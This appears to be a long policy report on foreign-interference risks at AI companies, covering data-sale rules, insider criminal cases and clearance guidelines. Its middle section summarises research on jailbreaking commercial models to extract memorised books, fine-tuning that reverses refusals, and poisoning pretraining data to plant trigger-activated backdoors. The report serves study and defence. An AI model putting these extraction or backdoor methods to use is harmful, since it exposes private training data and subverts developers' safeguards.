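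If a US firm paid mathematicians to write 50,000 worked problems and sold them to a laboratory in Beijing, CFIUS would have no role, because nobody would be acquiring any part of an American business. The data rule probably would not stop the sale either, because it protects personal data about Americans and expressly excludes information that does not relate to individuals. Dagher argues that officials can stop such sales under existing law, but they would have to use other powers.

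Subcontracting is another gap in the rule. Suppose the Boston company sends its 50,000 health records to a labelling firm in Manila, and that firm, without telling the company, hires people in Shenzhen to do the work. According to the Federal Register's examples, neither contract is restricted, because the American company dealt with a Philippine firm, which is not a covered person, and the Philippine firm's hiring is between foreign parties. That would change if the American company had arranged the subcontracting to evade the rule.

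Defenders of the system can answer that it already covers much more than shareholders. The data rule covers vendors and employees, the FOCI form covers revenue and debt, and CFIUS's definition of control includes contracts and informal arrangements. A company's lawyers can also check an investor's ownership or an engineer's address before signing anything, but they have no comparable way to measure influence. A rule against foreign influence in general would apply to almost every company with large customers abroad.

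This answer works well for customers, whose payments leave records, but less well for contractors. When an American company sells bulk data to a buyer in a third country, the rule requires the seller to forbid resale to covered persons in the contract and to report known or suspected violations within 14 days. The Justice Department did not impose these duties on companies that send data to a foreign vendor. An AI company can still include such a clause in its labelling contracts and ask the vendor where its workers live.

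## Experiments on recovering or altering training data through a model

The Justice Department treats a licence for a chatbot as a sale of health records if the chatbot can reproduce them. Agencies also assume that a hostile party can change how a model behaves by tampering with its training data. Researchers have tested whether models can reproduce their training data and whether such tampering works, mostly with published books and small models that they trained themselves.

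### What memorisation means

According to Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, a model's weights store statistical relationships learned from the training text, rather than storing documents as a database does. The model uses these relationships to generate new text, usually with some randomness. For most documents the relationships are too weak to reproduce the original wording, but for a few they are strong enough for the model to repeat long passages almost word for word.

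*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) defines a model as having memorised a document if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that document. Extraction means deliberately making the model produce such a copy. A failed extraction does not prove that the text is absent from the weights, because a better method might still find it.

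In the usual test, researchers give a model 50 tokens of a training document and check whether it continues with the next 50 exactly. Fifty tokens is about 38 words, too long for an exact match to plausibly be a coincidence. The test misses copies with small errors. *How much more extraction risk do we find when we count near-verbatim cases?*, by Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, found significantly more extraction with those included.

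As early as 2021, researchers extracted names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Newer work differs mainly in how much text it recovers.

### Recovering whole books

Researchers have recovered the most training data from open-weight models, which they can run with any settings they like. In *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 200 books from Books3, a collection that several developers have used for training. The results varied greatly by model and book, but in extreme cases a model had memorised an entire book. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce the first Harry Potter novel almost word for word from a short opening passage.

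Companies that sell access to their models add refusals and filters to prevent this. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to get around them in August and September 2025. They gave four commercial models the opening words of 13 books and asked for the rest. These were their best results for the first Harry Potter novel:

| Model | Share recovered | Jailbreak needed | Cost of continuing the text |
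|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | Yes | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | No | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | No | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | Yes | $1.37 |

The shares count only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, and even 4% of the novel is about 3,200 words. The shares can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low score may reflect the refusal more than a lack of memorised text.

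Harry Potter was unusually easy to extract. Most of the other attempts recovered 10% of the book or less, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced nearly all of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. The researchers could not extract one of the 13 books, the romance *The Duchess War*, from any of the four models. As a check, they also tried a novel published after the models' training had ended and, as expected, could not extract it.

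All four models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their successors may behave differently. The researchers told the companies about the problem in September 2025, but three months later the method still worked on some of the systems.

### What further training brings back

Refusals and filters affect a model's output but may leave the memorised text in place. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the harmless task of turning plot summaries into prose. When given summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data, the models reproduced up to 85–90% of some books, although the prompts contained none of the books' text.

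That figure is not comparable with the Harry Potter results, because Liu and colleagues counted every match of five words or more and combined 100 attempts at each excerpt. When they tested the models on authors not in the fine-tuning data, more than three-quarters of the matched words were in runs of fewer than ten words. But the models reproduced some books in much longer passages. For example, GPT-4o reproduced 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline* in passages of more than 50 words. Before fine-tuning, its longest match with any of the 81 test books was 26 words.

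Meta has published Llama 3.1 405B both as a raw model and as an assistant trained from it, and the researchers compared the two. The raw model reproduced large parts of the books. The assistant reproduced almost none of the text, but after fine-tuning it reproduced most of what the raw model had.

Deliberate attempts to make a model forget may have the same weakness. Researchers at Microsoft and the University of Massachusetts recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

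The risk depends on the kind of access a foreign service has. An ordinary customer has to get past refusals and filters, and the company can log every attempt. A customer who can fine-tune the model may be able to undo the refusals, but still works on the company's systems. A thief who has copied the weights can work where the company can't monitor them. An assessment of what a company would lose if its weights were stolen should therefore include some of its training data.

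### Why medical records are different from novels

Repetition is the best-established cause of memorisation. Each time a passage appears in training, the weights shift slightly towards reproducing it. Larger models also memorise more. A bestseller may appear in the training data many times, in pirated copies and quotations, but a hospital record may appear only once, so a model is much less likely to reproduce the record in full.

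Rare details carry a different risk. A model can learn medical knowledge from patterns across many patients, but it can reproduce a passport number only by memorising it, because no pattern predicts one. Researchers recovered contact details from GPT-2, some of which had appeared in only one training document. The most exposed details are probably distinctive and repeated, such as a patient number printed at the top of every page of a file.

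The book researchers also knew how each book began and had a copy to check the output against, advantages that a spy would usually lack. A foreign service looking for a general's medical history might get a convincing diagnosis that the model had made up. Some tests assess whether a particular text was in the training data, but according to RC Trust's *When language models remember too much*, the computer scientist Ivan Habernal said in a 2026 talk that they provide evidence rather than definitive proof.

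A spy could blackmail someone with one true diagnosis, without recovering a whole file. The 2025 conference paper *Unveiling LLM Training Privacy through Recollection and Ranking* describes an attack closer to this situation, which uses a model trained on the original documents to fill in personal details that have been blanked out. On one dataset, the first guess was right about 26% of the time, according to a summary by martinyeung (2026) on iThome, a Taiwanese technology site. The attacker already had the rest of each document, as someone might after a leak of supposedly anonymous records.

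The experiments make it unsafe to assume that models never leak medical or government records, but they don't establish how often this happens. An intelligence service that wanted complete records would still do better to get the original files, for example from an employee.

### The 250-document experiment

Changing a model through its training data is called poisoning. In the most studied form, the attacker plants a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a particular trigger appears in its input. Ordinary tests are unlikely to contain the trigger, so they can easily miss the backdoor.

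Earlier researchers assumed that to poison a model, an attacker had to control a fixed share of its training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute challenged this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training data of each.

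One hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them totaled about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest models' training data. The researchers suggest that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which would offset the extra clean text.

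The backdoor in the main experiment was fairly harmless, making the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. In smaller experiments, the researchers made a model switch from English to German, and used poisoned fine-tuning data to make models answer harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. In these cases, too, the number of planted examples mattered much more than their share of the data.

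Souly and colleagues did not test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training would survive the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. More training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor. Anthropic said it was unclear whether the result would hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also said that an attacker's main difficulty is getting chosen documents into the training data, a step the researchers carried out themselves.

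### Whether backdoors last and planted text gets in

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, showed that a more dangerous backdoor can survive later training on clean data. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining data of three small models, then used clean data to train the models as agents that carry out commands on a computer. When the trigger appeared, the largest model, with 4 billion weights, issued the attacker's command for 92.7% of test prompts, and the smallest did so for 13.1%. The poisoned models performed as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

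In the 92.7% result, a prompt counted as a success if the model issued the command at least once in 32 tries. A different kind of trigger worked for only 10.5% of prompts. The researchers planted about 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times as many as in the 250-document experiment, though the attack still worked some of the time with about 500,000. The researchers trained all three models on the same amount of text, so the study cannot show whether the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data.

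Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, looked at how planted text might get in. They estimated the chance that a comment left under a web page would end up in a training set:

3.4% of pages have comments × 71.9% of comments survive text extraction × 5.5% pass the filters ≈ 0.13%

At that rate, an attacker would have to target about 190,000 pages to get 250 documents into the training data. The researchers simulated the comments instead of posting them, so the estimate does not account for websites' spam defences.

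They also tested planted opinions, such as a preference for Boeing over Airbus. In their largest model, the poison raised the share of answers favouring the chosen company by 19 percentage points, but after clean instruction training the difference was less than three points. Larger models kept less of the bias, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. This may be because later training includes many ordinary questions and answers, which dilute a planted opinion, but never includes the trigger, so it does not correct the backdoor.

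Some planted material has reached real datasets, though the known cases come from people who object to AI companies copying their work. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found 564 documents produced by their tools in Common Crawl, a public web archive widely used for training. One tool produces deliberately faulty code. A public data-cleaning process accepted 93.6% of that code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code, because the filters check a document's form and not whether it is correct.

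A government can also influence models by publishing openly. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, found that models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less media freedom. This is a correlation, but they also traced Chinese state media into training data and ran training experiments. The state's share of web data can be large in small languages, up to 17.8% in Uyghur according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026). An openly state-owned newspaper is not covert, coercive or deceptive, so its effect on a model would not count as foreign interference. A developer may still want to limit that effect. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), for example, describes filtering Russian state propaganda out of the model's training data.

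### The agencies' advice on protecting data

The NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and Britain jointly published the guidance *AI Data Security* in May 2025, before most of these experiments. It is mainly for organisations that use AI, such as defence contractors and federal agencies, but much of it also applies to companies that train models.

The agencies recommend recording where each item came from in a signed log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The faulty code shows why this is useful, since its source was a better warning than its appearance. Pages collected from across the web are harder to deal with because nobody vouches for them. The agencies suggest trusting an item more if it appears on many websites, but an automated comment campaign could put the same claim on thousands of sites. They advise organisations not to use web data if they cannot check it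 properly.

A cryptographic hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if anyone alters the file. Some datasets are just lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy addresses whose owners have let them lapse and replace the content there, for as little as $60 according to the agencies. A hash would reveal the replacement, but it cannot show that a document was harmless when someone first added it to the list.

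Later research undercuts the agencies' recommendation that developers add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months after the agencies made it, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents still worked with 20 times as much clean text. Training on clean data after the poisoned documents may help more than mixing clean data in with them.

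The agencies say that an AI system's output should generally have the same classification as its input data. The book experiments suggest treating weights the same way. If a ministry fine-tunes a model on secret personnel files, it should guard the weights as closely as the files, because the model's refusals to reproduce them may fail. Removing duplicate records, which the agencies recommend for accuracy, should also reduce memorisation.

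The agencies also tell organisations to protect data against insiders from the moment it arrives, and to have each person sign the changes they make. If a foreign service bribed a worker at a labelling contractor to write a few hundred bad examples, the files would pass every integrity check, because the worker was authorised to write them. A second person's review might catch the examples. If it did not, investigators could still use the signatures to find whose account they came from.

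## Criminal cases involving employees of AI companies

Criminal courts are the main place where the government has to present evidence against a named employee in public and let the defense answer it. Few such cases involve AI companies. The clearest example of a foreign state recruiting insiders to get users' data comes from Twitter, about a decade ago.

A complaint or indictment contains allegations. A conviction establishes only the facts the charge requires, either through a guilty plea or because a jury found them proved beyond reasonable doubt. Economic espionage requires that the defendant intended or knew that a foreign government would benefit. Acting as an undeclared foreign agent requires working under a foreign government's direction or control, but the work need not involve secrets. Stealing trade secrets and secretly recording a conversation are crimes regardless of who benefits,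 so a conviction for either does not show whether a foreign state was involved.

### Saudi agents at Twitter

In November 2019, prosecutors in San Francisco charged two former Twitter employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, and a go-between, Ahmed Almutairi, with acting as illegal agents of Saudi Arabia. Abouammo, an American, managed Twitter's relations with media figures in the Middle East. Alzabarah, a Saudi, was an engineer who helped keep the site running. Neither employee's job required him to look at users' private details, but Twitter's internal tools let both of them do so.

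Almutairi and Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees, Abouammo and Alzabarah, between November 2014 and May 2015, according to the complaint summarised in the Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and Saudi National Charged*. Gonzales reported in *Two Twitter Employees Charged with Spying for Saudi Arabia* that Abouammo allegedly received up to $300,000 and a Hublot watch. Alzabarah allegedly passed on as many as 6,000 profile records, according to The Register (2019). Such records can include an email address, a phone number and login IP addresses, which are often enough for police to identify someone posting under a false name.

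Twitter seems not to have noticed the searches on its own. *The New York Times* reported in 2018 that Western intelligence officials had warned the company in late 2015 that the Saudis were grooming Alzabarah. Managers confronted him that December, took his laptop and put him on leave. The next day he flew to Saudi Arabia, where American courts could not reach him.

In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as a Saudi agent, laundering money and falsifying records, among other charges, and acquitted him on several counts. The judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentence, and the Department of Justice's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, lists a re-sentencing. His later appeal to the Supreme Court concerned where the government could try him for falsifying records, and did not challenge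 the finding that he had worked for Saudi Arabia.

Prosecutors could trace money from a Saudi official to Abouammo, show that he had looked up accounts the official cared about, and produce a false invoice he had given the FBI to explain a payment. Most of the other cases in this section lack this kind of evidence.

It is less clear how much harm the searches did. Abdulrahman al-Sadhan, a Red Crescent worker in Riyadh who had mocked the Saudi government from an anonymous Twitter account, disappeared into custody in 2018 and later received a 20-year sentence. He sued Twitter, but it remains unknown how the Saudi authorities linked him to the account, according to Fortune's *Saudi who anonymously mocked the kingdom sues Twitter after being exposed* (2023).

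Many AI companies now have the same weakness that Twitter, a social media company, had in 2015. Engineers who keep a chatbot running may be able to read customers' conversations, which can reveal far more than a phone number.

### Linwei Ding at Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen also known as Leon Ding, joined Google in May 2019 and worked on software that made graphics processors more efficient for machine learning, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups* (2026). Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to his personal Google Cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips, networking cards and software used in the supercomputers that train Google's models.

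According to the 2024 indictment, Ding avoided detection by pasting text from Google's files into the Notes app on his company laptop, converting the notes to PDFs and uploading the PDFs. Google's security staff noticed a problem only in December 2023, when he uploaded more files during a trip to China. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he no longer had the files. He resigned later that month. Google then learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of a start-up called Zhisuan, and found from camera footage that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office door while Ding was in China.

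Prosecutors relied on Ding's business plans to connect the theft to the Chinese state. Documents described copying and upgrading Google's computing platform for China's needs, and Ding had applied to a government-sponsored talent programme. On 29 January 2026, after three hours of deliberation, a jury convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). The Department of Justice's announcement, *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, described the theft as "for the benefit of the People's Republic of China".

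Judge Vince Chhabria set aside Ding's espionage convictions because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government during the relevant period, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). The seven theft convictions, each with a maximum sentence of ten years, remained. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year in prison less one day, two years of supervised release and about $189,000 in restitution. He also imposed a fine, which Business Today put at $25,000 and Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, at $2,500.

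Timing may have weakened the espionage case. Ding made most of his uploads by spring 2023 and applied to the talent programme late that year. His statements to officials in Shanghai that autumn are poor evidence of his intent when he copied a chip design a year earlier. A founder may also apply for a government programme simply to get money and contacts.

A counterintelligence officer could accept the judge's ruling and still consider the case serious. A Chinese start-up with Google's designs could help China catch up, and the state could later ask the company for the files, so the consequence for the United States might be much the same whatever the founder intended. Under the ruling, Ding can fairly be described as convicted of stealing trade secrets, but not of spying.

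### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer and Saudi citizen, on 9 October 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff had found an audio recorder on 30 September, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. OpenAI's leaders used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments. The recorder was hidden with toilet paper and its contents were encrypted. The company concluded that it had been there since about 28 September. Security cameras had recorded Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he had no authority to use it.

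According to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*, investigators also accused Alfozan of using his wife's chatbot account to ask how to build a continuous recorder, make it respond to speech and encrypt its memory card. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bugging Case* (2026), which relays CNBC's reporting, says prosecutors reported finding hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of meetings or conversations at OpenAI throughout September. If the device in the television dated from 28 September, the earlier recordings must have come from another device or from the same one elsewhere.

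In later filings, prosecutors alleged that Alfozan had sorted AI-generated transcripts by date and content, and that at least one recording involved representatives of a foreign government (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026). They also alleged that he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). Focal News says the device was planted on 5 October, which cannot be right because OpenAI staff found it on 30 September.

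Prosecutors charged Alfozan with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications, a crime punishable by up to five years in prison. Early reports mentioned no espionage charge and no official finding that he acted for a state. However, in commenting on the arrest, Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, spoke of protecting American intellectual property from "foreign threats", and the US attorney in San Francisco of prosecuting people who try to steal American technology.

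Most of the public evidence about Saudi Arabia comes from a bail dispute. In *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room*, Ortutay and Marcelo (2026) reported that prosecutors said Alfozan had been in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in the kingdom. He allegedly replied that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock had vested. His wife and baby son flew out the day after his arrest on tickets that prosecutors said a Saudi military official had booked and paid for. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his entire bond. Magistrate Judge Alex Tse asked whether the offer would hold even at $10 million and compared it to a blank cheque.

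Alfozan's lawyers said he had lived in the United States for 15 years, was a permanent resident and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. They said the couple had bought one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia more than two weeks before the device was allegedly planted, because they planned to spend his paternity leave there.

Prosecutors offered the evidence to show that he might flee, and it supports that claim better than it supports a claim of spying. A government may help a citizen in trouble abroad without ever having given that person orders. In 2016, for example, the Saudi consulate posted bail for a student in Oregon accused of killing a teenager in a hit-and-run. He vanished before his trial, but nobody suggested that he was a spy. An engineer might also talk openly with a royal about a job at a new AI venture.

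Evidence of instructions, payment for the recordings, or their delivery to a Saudi official would be much more telling. Ortutay and Marcelo noted in October that prosecutors had not said what Alfozan might have wanted to do with the recordings. If he made them, he could have been working for Saudi Arabia, collecting material for a future employer, or acting for a private reason.

In October prosecutors told the court that the investigation was still active and that they might bring more charges, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI Employee Accused of Planting Device Had Saudi Backing* (2026). In November the defence asked for Alfozan's release, arguing that the government had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets or acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence was wrong to assume they had finished investigating. On 24 November Tse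 agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said.

The next day, prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody, again citing his ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) also reported the motion. The court scheduled a hearing for 3 December. Reports of the motion mention no espionage or foreign-agent charge. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty, and jury selection is due to begin on 20 January 2027.

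### Xuechen Li at xAI

Xuechen Li was an early engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and helped develop its Grok chatbot. In August 2025 xAI sued him in a federal court in California. According to the complaint, Li sold about $7 million of company stock, accepted a job at OpenAI and, in late July, three days before he resigned, copied confidential files about Grok from his work laptop to a personal storage system. xAI said he renamed files and deleted browser records to hide the copying, and that when the company confronted him, he admitted in his lawyer's presence that he had taken the files.

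xAI found the copying in a review of its security logs about two weeks after he left. In early September 2025 the judge temporarily barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI while xAI tried to recover its material. His lawyers later told the court that the FBI was investigating him, and he invoked his right not to incriminate himself. Because this was a civil suit, xAI could start it without persuading a prosecutor, and would need to show only that its claims were more likely true than not.

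xAI did not allege that Li had acted for a foreign government. The alleged beneficiary was a competitor elsewhere in the San Francisco Bay Area, though xAI had trouble connecting OpenAI to the files. When it sued OpenAI separately, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the complaint in February 2026, with permission to file an improved version, because xAI had not adequately alleged wrongdoing by OpenAI itself.

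Li's case shows a limit of identifying spies by their behaviour. Ding copied files while planning to work elsewhere, hid what he was doing and soon resigned. According to xAI, Li did the same. A company that noticed this behaviour would have good reason to cut off the employee's access at once, but it could not tell from the behaviour alone whether the files were going to Beijing or to a nearby competitor.

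### Approaches and applications from outside

A foreign intelligence service may also approach company executives. In November 2026, news reports described contact between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a suspected Chinese spy. The reports are best read as describing an approach to a senior figure, which is not evidence that Huang gave anything away. The suspicion of spying is also not a court finding. Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train large models, so its chief executive would be an obvious target.

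North Korea places workers in companies on a large scale by having them apply for remote technology jobs under stolen or borrowed identities. If a company hires one, it posts a laptop to an address in the United States, where a paid helper plugs it in so that the worker can control it from abroad. The helper's home may hold dozens of these laptops. Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who ran one of these "laptop farms", was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Her operation helped North Koreans get work at more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

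The North Korean workers mainly want salaries, most of which go to their government, but their programming jobs also give them access to company systems. In June 2025 the Justice Department alleged that a worker abroad had used a laptop farm to reach files, including technical data under military export controls, at a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment. Even if wages were the main aim, the alleged conduct fits the definition of foreign interference because the worker used deception on behalf of a state to gain access.

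Amazon has counted nearly 3,900 suspected attempts by North Koreans to get jobs there, up from the more than 1,800 it reported in December 2025. This is by far the largest number in any of the cases here, but it counts attempts rather than people, and one team in North Korea or China can send dozens of applications under different names. Amazon decided which applications looked suspicious, so the total probably includes some ordinary fraudsters. It also includes only the attempts Amazon spotted, so the increase could be due to better checks rather than more North Korean applicants.

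Some fraudulent applicants pass the first hiring checks. KnowBe4, an American security-training company, hired a software engineer for its internal AI team in 2024 after four video interviews and a background check. The engineer's work laptop began loading malicious software almost as soon as it arrived, and KnowBe4's security team cut off its access the same day. Amazon identified another worker, hired through a contractor, partly because keystrokes from a laptop supposedly in use in Arizona took slightly too long to reach the company.

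Screening out applicants with foreign passports would do little to stop this scheme, because the workers pose as Americans. Employers can check identity in other ways, but these have their own legal limits.

### The cases compared

| Case | Role of a foreign state | What was taken or sought | First detected by | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmad Abouammo, Twitter | Proved at trial | Users' personal data | Government, by public accounts | Convicted as a Saudi agent; appeals court ordered a new sentence |
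| Ali Alzabarah, Twitter | Alleged | Up to 6,000 users' records | Government, which warned Twitter | Left for Saudi Arabia; no trial |
| Linwei Ding, Google | Alleged; a jury accepted it, but the judge did not | Trade secrets about AI hardware and software | Employer | Convicted of theft only; one year in prison less a day |
| Xuechen Li, xAI | None alleged | Alleged trade secrets about Grok | Employer | Civil suit and a temporary limit on his work |
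| Abdulrahman Alfozan, OpenAI | Saudi contacts alleged; no such charge reported | Recorded meetings that may include trade secrets | Employer | Pleaded not guilty; trial due in January 2027 |
| North Korean remote workers | Alleged against the workers; American helpers convicted of fraud | Mostly wages, sometimes code or technical data | Employers and government | Prison for some helpers; most workers out of reach |

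No court in these cases has found that someone took a model's weights or a training dataset. The secrets in Ding's case concerned the machines used for training, and the Saudi operation at Twitter targeted personal data at a company that was not then building chatbots. Agencies that warn about the theft of weights or customer conversations are therefore extrapolating from cases about related kinds of information. The extrapolation is reasonable, since an employee who can copy a chip design can probably copy other files too.

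Google and xAI found the copied files themselves, and OpenAI found the recorder. At Twitter, where the state's role is best proved, the warning came from intelligence officials. With so few cases, this pattern could be chance, but it fits the division described earlier, in which companies can see what their staff open and agencies may know which staff interest a foreign intelligence service.

Abouammo, an American citizen, is the only employee in the table whom a jury convicted as a foreign agent and whose conviction was upheld on appeal. His case shows that the Saudi officials looked for people with access who would take their money, and that being American did not exclude him. One conviction cannot establish that citizenship is useless as a warning sign.

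### Why cases cannot give a rate

It is tempting to divide the number of cases by the number of people who work at AI companies and call the result the risk per employee. But a case becomes public only after several other things have happened:

public cases = agents × share detected × share charged in public

The number of public criminal cases does not show how many employees of AI companies work for foreign services, because nobody knows what share of these agents is detected. Calculating that share would require a count of the agents who have not been found. Suppose 30,000 people at AI companies have access to sensitive files. There would be three public cases if five of them (one in 6,000) were agents and the authorities caught and charged 60%, but also if 300 of them (one in 100) were agents and the authorities caught and charged 1%.

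Undetected agents may also differ from those who get caught. Ding uploaded files to a cloud account that his employer ran, and whoever bugged OpenAI's conference room left the recorder where staff could find it. A better-trained agent might read a document on screen, remember the important part and copy nothing. If companies build their monitoring around the known cases, they will get better at finding people who download files in bulk, and new cases will then seem to confirm that spies work this way.

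The choices of prosecutors and employers also affect what appears in court records. Prosecutors may bring a simple charge that they can prove from camera footage instead of an espionage charge that would require them to reveal an intercepted message or an informant. They may also bring no case, for example because the suspect has left the country. An employer that catches someone with its files may prefer to dismiss the person, get the files back and sign a confidential settlement.

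Investigators also find more theft in the groups they examine most closely. If two groups of 1,000 engineers each include ten who have taken files, and the FBI examines half of the first group but only a twentieth of the second, it should find about five thieves in the first and perhaps one or none in the second. The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from 2018 to 2022, directed more scrutiny towards people with links to China.

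Even a known case can be reclassified. Ding would have been on a list of economic spies at AI companies compiled in February 2026, but not on one compiled by the same rule that September, although nothing about what he did at Google had changed.

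## Rules for judging employees with foreign ties

Security officials and employers have to judge the risk an employee poses before there is any offense for a criminal court to try, often knowing only that the person has relatives or property abroad or holds a foreign passport. The US government has detailed rules for judging such ties in people who handle classified information. Most employees of AI companies are never assessed under those rules, so export controls and employment law matter more in their cases.

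### The clearance guidelines

The Director of National Intelligence also serves as the government's Security Executive Agent, who sets the rules for security clearances. The Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually called Directive 4, cover anyone who needs access to classified information or holds a sensitive government position, including contractors' staff. An official called an adjudicator reads the results of a background investigation and weighs them under 13 guidelines, on subjects from debt to drug use. The first three concern loyalty and foreign ties:

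| Guideline | Concern | What can count against someone | What can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: Allegiance | The person may be disloyal to the United States | Supporting espionage, sabotage or terrorism, or associating with people who attempt them | Having been unaware of a group's unlawful aims, and leaving on learning of them |
| B: Foreign influence | Foreign ties may divide the person's loyalties or expose them to pressure | Relatives, friends or large investments abroad that create a heightened risk; unreported contacts | Deep ties to the United States; relatives whose work and location make pressure unlikely; prompt reports of approaches |
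| C: Foreign preference | The person may put another country first | Applying for foreign citizenship; hiding a foreign passport; seeking a foreign government job | Dual citizenship that comes only from birth or parents; willingness to renounce it |

Guideline A lists only signs of disloyalty because, in the directive's words, "there is no positive test for allegiance". Under Guideline C, a second passport does not by itself disqualify a US citizen, but hiding it might.

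For most engineers born abroad, Guideline B matters more, because even a completely loyal person can be vulnerable to pressure. A foreign service might threaten a brother's job or offer to pay for a mother's operation. Contact with relatives abroad raises a concern only if it creates a "heightened risk" of exploitation or pressure. Adjudicators also consider whether the relatives' country is known to target Americans for secrets, so an applicant with parents in Toronto has a much easier case than one with parents in Shanghai.

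The directive prohibits discrimination by national origin. Officials can still treat family ties to China and Canada differently because they are assessing which government could put pressure on an applicant's relatives, not where the applicant was born. But most applicants with parents in Shanghai were born in China, so the extra scrutiny falls mainly on people born there.

After going through the guidelines, adjudicators must judge the "whole person", which means weighing all reliable information, favourable and unfavourable. They consider how serious and recent any misconduct was, whether the person acted voluntarily, how easily someone could pressure them and whether the problem is likely to recur. One serious problem can still justify a refusal. If the specific risk looks manageable, the adjudicator can recommend approval with safeguards.

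Adjudicators must resolve any remaining doubt in favour of national security, whereas a criminal court must acquit if reasonable doubt remains. A refused clearance is therefore not evidence that the applicant has done anything wrong.

Under a 1995 executive order, only US citizens can normally hold a security clearance, so nationality matters before an agency weighs foreign ties. An agency can give a non-citizen with rare skills limited access, but only to information that the United States could release to that person's home country, which would be very little for a Chinese citizen.

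### A researcher with parents in Chengdu

Suppose a researcher grew up in Chengdu, moved to California ten years ago and recently became a US citizen. Her parents, both retired schoolteachers, still live in Chengdu, and she phones them every Sunday. She owns nothing in China. Her employer wins a classified contract and asks the government to give her a security clearance.

Guideline A (allegiance to the United States) should not be a problem for the employee, since being born in China is not a sign of disloyalty. Guideline C (foreign preference) should not be a problem either, because she lost her Chinese citizenship under Chinese law when she became an American and has not sought any benefit from China since.

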